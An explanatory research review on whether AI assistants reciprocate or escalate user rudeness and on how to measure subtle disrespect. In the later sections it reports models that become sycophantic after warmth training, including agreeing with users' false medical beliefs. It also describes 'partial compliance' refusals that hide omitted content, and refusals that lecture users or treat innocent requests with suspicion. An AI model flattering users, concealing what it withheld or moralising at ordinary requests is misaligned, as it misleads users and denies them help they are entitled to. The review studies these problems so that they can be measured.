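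### The incivility spiral

Andersson and Pearson's 1999 theory describes a spiral that starts when one person does something that another takes as a breach of respect, such as sending a curt e-mail. The recipient feels unfairly treated and responds with a slight, the first person answers with another, and so on. The exchange reaches a tipping point when one of them feels personally attacked and may become openly hostile. Either person can end it before then by apologising or letting a remark pass.

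The theory combines three claims that could be true separately: people respond to a slight with a slight (reciprocation), they are rude to people who had nothing to do with it (spread), and each response is worse than the last (rising intensity). For example, two colleagues who trade one sarcastic remark a day for a year are reciprocating without escalating.

Whether a spiral grows depends on how strongly each person responds to the other's rudeness. Suppose that when A is one point ruder, B becomes *a* points ruder, and when B is one point ruder, A becomes *b* points ruder. A one-point slight from A then leads A to become *a* × *b* points ruder in reply to B. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the successive slights measure 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the quarrel dies out. If both are 1.2, the slights grow from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. This model leaves out the tipping point, where the response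 would suddenly jump.

### Evidence from people

Meier and Gross (2015), in *Episodes of incivility between subordinates and supervisors*, had employees fill in a very short survey after every interaction with their supervisor over two weeks. They rated the supervisor's behaviour and their own from 1 (very civil) to 7 (very uncivil). The analysis covered 1,449 interactions reported by 114 people.

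Meier and Gross found that, overall, a supervisor's incivility did not predict how uncivil the employee would be in their next interaction, but an average of 16.5 hours passed between interactions. When they looked only at interactions on the same day, one extra point of incivility from the supervisor predicted 0.27 points more from the employee immediately afterwards. The effect fell to 0.03 points after four hours, and it was statistically detectable only within about 2.4 hours. It was stronger on days when employees had felt exhausted in the morning.

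This supports reciprocation over short periods, though only in an analysis that followed a null result in the full data. It doesn't support rising intensity, because a response of 0.27 is far below 1 and supervisors were no ruder in the next interaction after an employee had been uncivil to them. However, each interaction got a single score, so the survey could not detect a quarrel that escalated and ended within one meeting. Most interactions were civil, with average scores close to 2, so the study mainly compares polite meetings with slightly less polite ones.

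*Who Strikes Back?* (Rosen, Koopman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether incivility wears down people's self-control and so makes them uncivil in turn. Over ten workdays, 70 employees completed three surveys a day, which gave 482 complete days of data. The surveys included the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "blue" in letters of another colour and name the colour of the letters. Slower answers suggest less self-control.

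According to the abstract, incivility reduced self-control, which in turn led to more incivility towards others, but the detailed results are weaker. Experiencing incivility had no overall effect on self-control, though it did reduce self-control among employees who saw their workplace as highly political, meaning that colleagues put their own interests first. Even for them, experiencing one extra point of incivility on a five-point scale led, through reduced self-control, to only 0.005 points more incivility towards others later in the day. The remaining link between experiencing incivility and later committing it was 0.04 points and not statistically significant.

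Rosen and colleagues asked employees about incivility from and towards "one or more of my coworkers", so the study cannot distinguish people who were rude back to the offender from people who were rude to a bystander. Foulk and colleagues (2016) studied the spread of rudeness specifically and likened it to a viral contagion. Part of their explanation, as Rosen and colleagues describe it, is that rudeness activates related concepts in memory. People could therefore pass it on without being tired or wanting revenge.

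The clearest evidence of escalation comes from filmed arguments over parking spaces. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, summarise an earlier analysis of five such disputes, in which impoliteness rose in balanced steps on both sides. But the clips came from YouTube, where the uploaders had labelled them "rude" or "nasty". An argument that ended after two remarks would be much less likely to appear there, so the clips show that escalation happens but not how often a slight leads to it.

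### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant doesn't become exhausted over a working day, so the self-control explanation doesn't apply to it. The memory explanation has a closer parallel, because a language model computes each reply from the conversation so far. Rude text can make further rude text more likely, since one rude remark often follows another in human writing. Training an assistant to be polite works against this tendency. Tantucci and Culpeper call this conflict the "AI moral dilemma" and argue that it has no clear solution.

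In people, the urge to reciprocate may also fade over time because anger does. But when a user returns to a conversation with an assistant a day later, any insult from the day before is usually still in the text the model processes. Starting a new conversation removes it, unless a memory feature carries something over.

Even if an assistant never returns a user's insults, the user can still escalate. The assistant can start a spiral by annoying the user, or make a quarrel worse, for example by becoming curt, lecturing the user about manners or telling them to take a breath. A toxicity classifier would miss most of these responses.

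### Does a user's tone change the replies?

*Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026), a Google study, tested coding models with neutral, polite, rude, sarcastic and threatening requests. Answers to neutral requests scored highest for correctness, averaging 5.88 out of 10. Sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0%, or about half a point, and politeness lowered it by 4.7%. Threats made the models 52.9% more defensive.

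Defensiveness is the measure closest to disrespect, but a model can defend its code politely. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting level.

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They varied how polite the request was and whether it followed a polite conversation, an impolite one or none. In English, replies after an impolite conversation scored 0.030 points lower on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than replies after a polite one, while the tone of the request made no reliable difference. In Spanish, replies to blunt or challenging requests scored 0.068 points higher than replies to friendly ones. Neither factor had a reliable effect in Hindi.

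The quality score is the average of eight measures, only one of which is toxicity, so it is a weak measure of disrespect. Mehta and colleagues attribute the damage from impolite histories mainly to lower clarity and context retention. They calculate context retention by how similar the reply is in meaning to the user's earlier messages. If those messages were insulting, a model could lose points for ignoring the insults.

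In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring disrespect. They ran Perspective on conversations between 1,394 people and 21 models. Toxicity in the user's first message was the strongest predictor of toxicity in the replies. The coefficients imply that when the message's toxicity score was 0.5 higher, the reply's was about 0.1 higher. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that users can set the tone.

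However, users chose what to write about, and even a respectful reply may repeat a slur that the user's message mentioned. Replies to more toxic messages also scored higher for compassion and respect. But compassion can be unwelcome, as in the reassurance reply.

Of these three studies, only the one by Kyrychenko and colleagues scored disrespect separately, and its classifier misses most subtle forms. Tantucci and Culpeper cite another study, by Quan and Chen, in which ChatGPT responded to impolite requests by being less engaged instead of openly impolite. A user might feel brushed off by such replies.

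### Tests over several turns

Tantucci and Culpeper tested ChatGPT turn by turn on the parking disputes, giving it the transcript up to a certain point and asking for the most plausible response from the next speaker. They scored each response for impoliteness, with two points for every conventional insult or threat, one for every rude word and one for addressing someone as "you", and adjusted the score for length.

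ChatGPT's lines scored about half a point lower for impoliteness than the human lines, but their scores rose by 0.08 points per turn. Implied rudeness, such as sarcasm, appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's lines and 9% of the human ones. In one dispute, a man swore at a driver who had taken a parking space reserved for people with children. ChatGPT's version of his line was "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate". The scoring formula doesn't count implied rudeness, so the measured rise includes only overt rudeness.

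ChatGPT was writing dialogue for angry strangers, though, not replying to its own user. The real speakers were also becoming ruder, and the analysis of change over turns didn't control for how rude the previous remark was. The experiment shows that a model can write ruder replies as a quarrel escalates, and that it may use digs more than swear words when it does, but it doesn't show that an assistant would treat a user this way.

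In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models' replies to a user in 48 scripted conversations per model. In each conversation, the user made a harmless request, then moved to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. The table shows five of the models' replies to the fifth message.

| Model | Ended the conversation outright | Did some work on the task | Objected to or addressed the user's tone |
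|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 92% | 75% |

None of these columns measures disrespect. An assistant can object to insults calmly or sanctimoniously, and Guey and colleagues did not code replies for moral condemnation, empathy or humour. Ending an abusive conversation isn't necessarily disrespectful, although a user might feel dismissed. Because Guey and colleagues published all 2,240 replies, other researchers could score them for condescension without repeating the experiment.

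No model ended a conversation outright in the first three turns, but models ended 4 of 384 conversations at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. The script became more abusive at every turn, so the jump may be a reaction to the fifth message alone rather than to the accumulated abuse. In a smaller comparison on the same tasks, where users stayed frustrated without becoming abusive, models ended only 1 of 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones. This suggests that five turns of frustration are usually not enough to make a model end a conversation, though the two sets of messages differed in several other ways.

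### Why conversation logs can mislead

A developer can't replace experiments by checking ordinary logs, because disrespectful replies could be more common after rude messages even if the user's tone has no effect. When an assistant misunderstands a request, the user is more likely to become rude, and the next reply is also more likely to go wrong.

Suppose the assistant misunderstands the user in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations. In those, 20% of users respond rudely, and 10% of the assistant's next replies are disrespectful, whatever the user's tone. In the other 90,000 conversations, both rates are 1%.

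| | Disrespectful replies after rude messages | Disrespectful replies after other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant misunderstood | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) |
| Assistant understood | 9 of 900 (1%) | 891 of 89,100 (1%) |
| All conversations | 209 of 2,900 (7.2%) | 1,691 of 97,100 (1.7%) |

Disrespect appears about four times as common after rude messages as after other messages, although rudeness had no effect either with or without a misunderstanding. A developer who knew about every misunderstanding could analyze the two groups separately, but logs have no labels for misunderstandings.

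Real logs can be misleading in similar ways. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare chatbots. They used a list of phrases to flag hostile user messages. Flagged messages followed 3.16% of replies that contained an apology and 1.66% of other replies. Apologies may irritate people, but assistants also apologise when a conversation is already going badly. When Zeng and colleagues controlled for whether the user had just been hostile, the odds ratio for hostility after an apology fell from 1.56 to 1.25.

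Across models, the relationship was reversed, and those that apologised more received less hostility. This may be partly because different models attract different users. Harassment in a user's first message, before the model had replied, varied 36-fold between models, while harassment after a reply varied about 7-fold. Differences between two assistants' logs may therefore partly reflect differences between their users.

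### A randomised test

To avoid these problems, researchers can take 2,000 conversations, each cut off just before a user's message, and write a neutral and a rude version of that message. They would then choose at random which version the assistant receives. For someone asking about a spreadsheet option, the versions might be "Which menu is it in?" and "Which menu is it in, genius?"

The two versions must make the same request and contain the same information. "You never told me which menu, genius" would also accuse the assistant of leaving something out. If that accusation is false, the assistant could reply "As I already explained" to correct the user rather than to retaliate.

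Suppose raters find 40 disrespectful replies among 1,000 after rude messages, and 10 among 1,000 after neutral ones. The rates are 4% and 1%, which gives a ratio of 4 (95% confidence interval about 2.0 to 8.0) and a difference of 3 percentage points (margin of error about 1.4). Because tone was assigned at random, misunderstandings should be equally common in both groups, so the difference is good evidence that rude messages cause more disrespectful replies. Researchers should report both the ratio and the difference, since a ratio of 4 could also mean an increase from 0.01% to 0.04%.

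Random assignment also provides enough rude messages. At the 0.9% rate of rudeness in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, researchers would need about 111,000 ordinary conversations to find 1,000 rude users. A model judge with the error rates assumed earlier (70% sensitivity and 97% specificity) would make a true ratio of 4 appear to be about 1.5, because most of its flags in each group would be false positives.

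Raters may also excuse a sharp reply if they see that the user was rude first. To measure this, researchers could show the same reply to some raters below a rude message and to others below a neutral one. They should decide in advance whether asking a user to stop swearing counts as disrespect. If it does, an assistant could get a worse score for setting a reasonable boundary.

A third group of messages, such as "I've tried this three times and it still doesn't work," could express frustration without insulting the assistant. If the replies become just as patronising, the assistant is probably reacting to signs of distress rather than retaliating.

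### Testing for rising intensity

A single turn can show whether an assistant reciprocates rudeness, but not whether its disrespect escalates. Testing for escalation requires longer conversations that vary in the number of rude messages but end with the same message. For example, researchers could write conversations with eight user messages, make zero, three or six of the first seven rude, and end each conversation with the same neutral question. If the final replies are more disrespectful after more rude messages, the effect has built up over the conversation, because neither length nor the last message differs between conversations.

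Raters should score how severe the disrespect is as well as whether it is present, because disrespect can become more frequent without becoming more severe. For example, the share of final replies that are disrespectful could rise from 1% to 6% while nearly all the disrespectful ones remain mild. Researchers should also report how many conversations reach a high severity, because an average can hide sharp escalation in a few conversations.

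Placing the same three rude messages early or late in a conversation would show whether their effect fades, as it does in people. Mehta and colleagues describe "conversational inertia", in which a polite request does little to undo the effect of earlier impolite ones, but their score measures quality, so it can't show whether the same happens with respect.

To test whether disrespect spreads, researchers need a third party. In a group chat, one person could be rude to the assistant before another asks it a polite question. The rudeness has spread if the second person gets a more disrespectful reply than they would have after a civil exchange. The same design works for AI agents. Researchers could send one agent rude or neutral messages, have it hand a task to a second agent, and score the second agent's messages to someone else.

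### The limits of simulated users

Scripted conversations can't show a complete spiral, because the user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. Guey and colleagues, for example, sent all five messages even when a model had ended the conversation at the fourth turn. A language model playing the user can react, and researchers can run thousands of conversations this way, but its reactions may differ from a real person's.

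*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) simulated cooks with different levels of politeness asking an assistant for help. The real conversations it drew on contained no impolite users, so the impolite profile was based on linguistic theory. A profile like this can produce plausible rudeness without showing when a real cook would lose patience. A simulated user may also keep insulting the assistant when a person would leave, or become polite again because of its training.

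In real logs, too, if calm users get their answer and leave, later turns will contain a higher share of angry users even if nobody's mood has changed. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by following only conversations of at least twelve user messages. Their phrase list flagged insults, threats and similar hostility in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages, so the rise was not due to calm users leaving. But only 30% of the flagged insults they checked were genuine, and the figures describe users' hostility, not the assistants'.

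Researchers need human participants to measure how an assistant's disrespect affects users. With participants' consent, an experiment could randomly add a phrase such as "As I already explained" to some of an assistant's replies and score each participant's next message for rudeness. If participants became 0.5 points ruder for each point of disrespect from the assistant, and the randomised test showed that the assistant became 0.1 points more disrespectful for each point of rudeness from the user, one point of disrespect would add only 0.05 points to the assistant's next reply. A typical slight would then fade almost at once, and a developer would do better to reduce first slights than to train the assistant to calm quarrels, unless a few conversations still passed a tipping point.

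## Can a measure tell disrespect from candour, caution and cultural style?

An assistant sometimes has to tell users that they are wrong or that it won't help, and many people dislike hearing either, however tactful the wording. If a disrespect score rises whenever the assistant corrects or refuses a user, a developer who tries to lower the score will make the assistant more agreeable without making it more respectful. Such a score lacks discriminant validity. Researchers can test for this problem by varying the content and wording of replies independently.

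### The four-reply test

Suppose one user thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, another thinks it isn't, and both ask the assistant whether they are right. The same answer corrects one and agrees with the other. Researchers could write it in two ways. The respectful version is "The Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon. It's very long, but only a few metres wide." The dismissive version adds "Obviously" at the start and "This isn't a hard question" at the end. Each user gets both versions, which makes four replies. The scores below, from 0 (no disrespect) to 4, are invented.

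| Reply | Sound score | Poor score |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful agreement | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Respectful correction | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Dismissive agreement | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Dismissive correction | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The effect of wording is the average score for the dismissive replies minus the average for the respectful ones. The effect of correction is the average for the corrections minus the average for the agreements. On the sound score, dismissive wording adds 2.1 points and correction adds 0.2. On the poor score, wording adds 0.9 and correction adds 1.3, so a respectful correction is rated as more disrespectful than a dismissive agreement. Researchers who tested the poor score only on corrections would miss this fault, because the score does rise with dismissive wording.

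The effect of correction doesn't have to be zero. "This isn't a hard question" is more insulting to someone who has just got the answer wrong, so one of the two dismissive replies may in fact be more disrespectful than the other. But the two respectful replies should score almost the same.

A toxicity classifier that scores only the reply would show no effect of correction here, because its input doesn't include what the user believed. Real corrections often contain phrases such as "that's wrong", which might raise the score. Researchers should therefore add pairs that state the verdict ("That's right" and "That's wrong"), along with curt versions to check whether the measure penalises bluntness. They would need to cover many topics, and they should tell raters the correct answers, since a rater who shares the user's misconception may take offence on the user's behalf.

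### Refusals and lectures

The same design works for refusals. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet. The assistant can explain or decline, and either way it can add a lecture, such as "It's important to respect other people's property." A sound disrespect score should rise when the lecture is added, because the lecture treats the user as a likely thief. Declining should affect the score much less, though it might still have a small effect, because refusing an innocent request can also imply suspicion.

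Asking users how much they liked a reply won't separate disrespect from caution. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans imagine themselves with benign or malicious motives and rate chatbot replies to ambiguous requests. Participants preferred full answers, even when their assigned motive was malicious. They liked bare refusals such as "I can't answer that" least, and refusals that gave a reason or suggested something else fell in between. Every refusal would therefore get a lower satisfaction score than a full answer, including refusals a developer is right to insist on.

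Participants liked "partial compliance" best of the refusals. This kind of reply gives general information without usable details and never mentions that anything is missing. It reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Zheng and colleagues recommend it, but they also describe it as deliberately vague and as creating an illusion of compliance. Some users who later discovered the omission might feel more slighted than if the assistant had openly refused, and ratings collected straight after a reply can't measure that reaction.

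*As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024) also reports that people found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less appropriate than other styles, and generally appreciated being steered towards something else. But Zheng and colleagues did not test refusals that included a lecture, so their results don't show how much moralising adds to the annoyance of being refused.

Models often give ethical reasons when they refuse harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the model's own rules. Newer models almost never apologised. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%.

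Neither figure measures disrespect. "That would be illegal" counts as an ethical reason, but it may be the most honest explanation. A reply can also apologise and still lecture the user. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots' refusals tend to open apologetically and then advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

Sympathy is even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues labelled refusals that showed concern for the user's feelings or welfare, but some of these implied that the user was ill. For example, when asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended seeing a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies can be as judgmental as open criticism, though the advice in this case may be sensible.

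Their model judge, GPT-5.5, agreed almost perfectly with human coders on the sympathy label (kappa 0.93). The label is reliable, but it covers both comfort and condescension. Agreement was weaker (kappa 0.59) on whether a refusal presented an alternative as morally better than the request, one of the labels closest to lecturing. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 cases that people had identified.

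### What happens when developers train on the score

A poor score does more damage when a developer trains a model on it, because training favours the changes that improve the score most. Suppose an assistant tends to give the dismissive correction from the four-reply test. Rewording it respectfully lowers the poor score from 2.4 to 1.4, while keeping the sneer but agreeing with the user lowers it to 1.0, assuming the score doesn't depend on whether the user is right. Rewording lowers the sound score from 2.6 to 0.4, while agreeing lowers it only to 2.3. Training for accuracy as well would help, but the two goals would conflict on the questions that users get wrong.

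*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) studies a related problem. The Oxford researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations, adding empathy and validation but keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version. The test questions covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, the user also expressed an emotion or a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting it might be London.

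| What the user's message contained | Average increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the task, so these increases are large. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of the averages in its main results.) A developer who ran only standard tests could have missed the problem. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates.

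To check whether the training process itself had increased errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

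These results are a good reason not to use warmth as a stand-in for respect. They do not show that removing disrespect makes a model less accurate, because Ibrahim and colleagues added empathy, validation and informality rather than removing slights. A reply can lack all three qualities without slighting anyone, as the blunt correction shows. The results for the cold models suggest that a model can use plain wording and still be accurate, but the study did not measure whether people found those models respectful.

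A direct test would start from the same kind of conversations but remove only the condescending and dismissive phrases. One copy of a model would train on the edited replies, and another on replies with a similar number of harmless phrases changed. If both copies then made about the same number of errors, removing disrespect would reduce accuracy little, if at all. The result might depend on the training method. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than they did, and the models they studied are no longer the latest.

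### Kindness that users take as condescension

The reassurance reply would score well for warmth, yet its warmth is what some users found condescending.

The warm models' errors may also be a form of condescension. If an assistant agrees with a false belief about medicine when the user sounds sad, it in effect treats that person as too fragile for the truth. The user probably won't notice, and a rater who doesn't know the medical facts may find the reply considerate. Researchers should therefore check accuracy as well as tone, but score them separately.

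Removing all reassurance would also be a mistake. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) compared warm and strictly procedural replies that GPT-5.2 wrote to the same messages. One message came from a user who had not slept for days and thought everyone would be better off without them. The user asked the assistant to stay and tell them what to do. Both replies urged the user to contact emergency or crisis services if they were in danger. Branch and Covaci thought the procedural reply might feel dismissive, while the warm one ("I can stay with you in this conversation") might promise more companionship than software can provide. They did not test the replies on users, but reassurance would probably be more welcome here than in an answer about dating.

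This suggests another test, which places the same reassurance after a message that expresses distress and after one that doesn't. This time the score should change, because in the second case the assistant assumes distress that the user hasn't expressed. A model judge therefore has to consider the user's state but ignore whether the assistant agreed with them.

### Norms across languages and cultures

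How direct people are depends partly on their language. In the 1980s, the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues compared how speakers of several languages word requests. Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers. Canadian French and German speakers were in the middle, and Australian English speakers were the least direct. The blunt correction might therefore seem more ordinary in Hebrew than in English, although requests between people are only a rough guide to corrections from a machine.

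The way people express sympathy may also vary between cultures. Branch and Covaci cite research suggesting that most language models express empathy in an English, "low-context" style, which spells things out, unlike the "high-context" style of Chinese conversation, which leaves more to be inferred from the situation. If that is right, a judge that learned mainly from English text could mark a considerate Chinese reply as cold because it lacks a phrase such as "I'm sorry you're going through this."

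Comparing average scores between countries makes sense only if the scale means the same thing in each. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A common way to test it is to model each item on a scale as

item score = τ + λ × disrespect + error

Here disrespect is the underlying level that people perceive in a reply, λ is how strongly the item responds to it, and τ is the item's expected score when disrespect is zero. Researchers fit the model in each country and check three things in order:

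1. The same items belong together in both countries.
2. Each item has the same λ. This would fail if briskness were a sign of disrespect in one country but only of efficiency in the other.
3. Each item has the same τ. Without this, differences in average scores may be misleading.

Suppose people in two countries perceive the same level of disrespect, 1.0, in a set of replies. For the item "used an unfriendly tone", λ is 0.8 in both countries, but τ is 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second, where people expect more friendliness from everybody. The average scores on this item are then 1.0 and 1.7, so the replies wrongly appear more disrespectful in the second country.

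If only a few items fail, researchers can drop them or let their values differ between countries. But an item that fails may be informative. Using an informal word for "you" might be a serious slight in one language and have no equivalent in another. A scale that kept only the items common to both languages would omit this slight.

The test also can't detect a difference that affects all the items alike. If people in one country are stricter about everything, their higher scores will appear in the model as more disrespect. Translating the four-reply test helps, because it compares replies within each country. If strictness adds half a point to every reply, it cancels out when researchers subtract the respectful replies' scores from the dismissive replies' scores. They can then see whether dismissive wording has a similar effect in both countries, and whether one country's raters also penalise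 corrections.

No published scale for disrespect from assistants seems to have passed such tests. The experiment by Mehta and colleagues in English, Hindi and Spanish measured the overall quality of replies rather than disrespect.

### The dispute over microaggressions

Psychologists have argued about many of these problems in research on microaggressions. Lilienfeld (2017) accepted that people subtly slight minorities, but argued that the research was too weak to support the training programmes based on it. Williams (2019) replied that the concept is well defined, and that research links microaggressions to prejudice in the people who commit them and to the mental health of their targets.

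Lilienfeld's most basic objection is that almost anything can count as a microaggression. In one study of trainee therapists, researchers classed both withholding criticism from Black trainees and criticising them heavily as microaggressions, so a supervisor could be faulted either way. Lilienfeld conceded that context might resolve some of these contradictions.

Lilienfeld and Williams also disagreed about how many people have to object to a remark for it to count as a microaggression. In *Microaggression Research and Application*, Lilienfeld (2019) reports that Williams proposed a cutoff of 30%, while acknowledging that the number was arbitrary. Lilienfeld answered that nobody would say people could reliably recognise a facial expression as happy if 70% of them disagreed. He also cited a survey that asked 2,300 Americans about seven remarks from a widely used list of microaggressions. Only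 one, "You are a credit to your race", offended most Black respondents, and 77% of them did not find "America is a melting pot" offensive.

The objection about boundaries applies fully to assistants. An assistant that harshly criticises an essay can seem contemptuous, and one that praises a bad essay to spare the writer's feelings can seem patronising. Both judgments may be right, since both replies can imply a low opinion of the writer. But a researcher who decides on the criteria only after reading the replies could call any feedback disrespectful. Researchers should therefore write the criteria beforehand and include examples of acceptable criticism.

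For an assistant, a 30% cutoff is easier to defend if it only describes how many users would object. It doesn't show that the other 70% missed something, or that the reply is disrespectful by every reasonable standard.

Lilienfeld also criticised relying on recipients' own reports. People who are prone to negative emotions tend to interpret ambiguous remarks negatively, so a questionnaire may partly measure their temperament. *Research on Microaggressions and Their Impacts Assesses Neither Microaggressions nor Their Impacts* adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has compared such questionnaires with the behaviour of the people who supposedly gave offence.

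This is less of a problem for assistants, because logs preserve the exact words and hundreds of people can rate the same reply. Researchers still need recipients' own reports but don't have to rely on them alone.

Researchers can score an assistant's wording without settling whether it has attitudes, so the dispute over hidden prejudice matters less here. Lilienfeld acknowledged a study in which people who said they were more likely to make microaggressive remarks also scored higher on measures of prejudice, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.45. He thought this was consistent with some, but not all, such remarks reflecting prejudice.

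Lilienfeld argued that most studies of harm can't establish that slights cause distress, because they only show a correlation at a single point in time. The best exception he found followed 152 Asian Americans for two weeks. On days with more microaggressions, they had worse moods and more physical complaints, even after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, though their measure of it was weak. A later reply, *Psychology Cannot Afford to Ignore the Many Harms Caused by Microaggressions*, cites many longitudinal studies that link everyday discrimination to psychological and medical problems.

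Those studies strengthen the case that slights from people do harm, but they are weak evidence that slights from assistants do. Everyday discrimination can include worse treatment in shops or at work and may be hard to escape, whereas someone who dislikes an assistant's tone can usually end the conversation.

### Do subtle slights from assistants harm users?

There is little direct evidence. Ludlage's experiment showed that an openly rude chatbot can make people feel worse within minutes, and some ChatGPT users said they cancelled subscriptions over GPT-5.2's tone. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, bare refusals reduced participants' stated willingness to use the chatbot again more than other refusals did. But the participants were playing assigned roles, and the bare refusals were also less useful, so tone may not have caused the difference.

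A study of a vaccination chatbot, which Branch and Covaci cite, comes closer to subtle disrespect. When the chatbot often failed to answer people's questions, wording that expressed empathy and support for their autonomy made them feel less autonomous. Like the reassurance reply, this result suggests that supportive language can backfire, though here the chatbot's failures were part of the cause.

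The most serious risk may be to users in crisis. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong. They worry that this could deepen users' shame, and note that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. But they analysed only the replies, so their study doesn't show how users reacted.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the subtle disrespect in an assistant's replies and then followed its users for weeks. A developer could run one without adding any slights, by removing existing ones from the replies to a random half of users. Suppose 5% of users normally leave each month and removing slights would reduce that to 4.5%. The experiment would need about 28,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most academics would struggle to reach that many users, though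 a company with millions could do it easily.

Counting how many users leave would miss some kinds of harm, since a user who feels foolish may stay but stop asking certain questions. It could also favour a flattering assistant that users enjoy but shouldn't trust. The experiment should also record whether users ask follow-up questions after a correction and whether they end up with the right answer.
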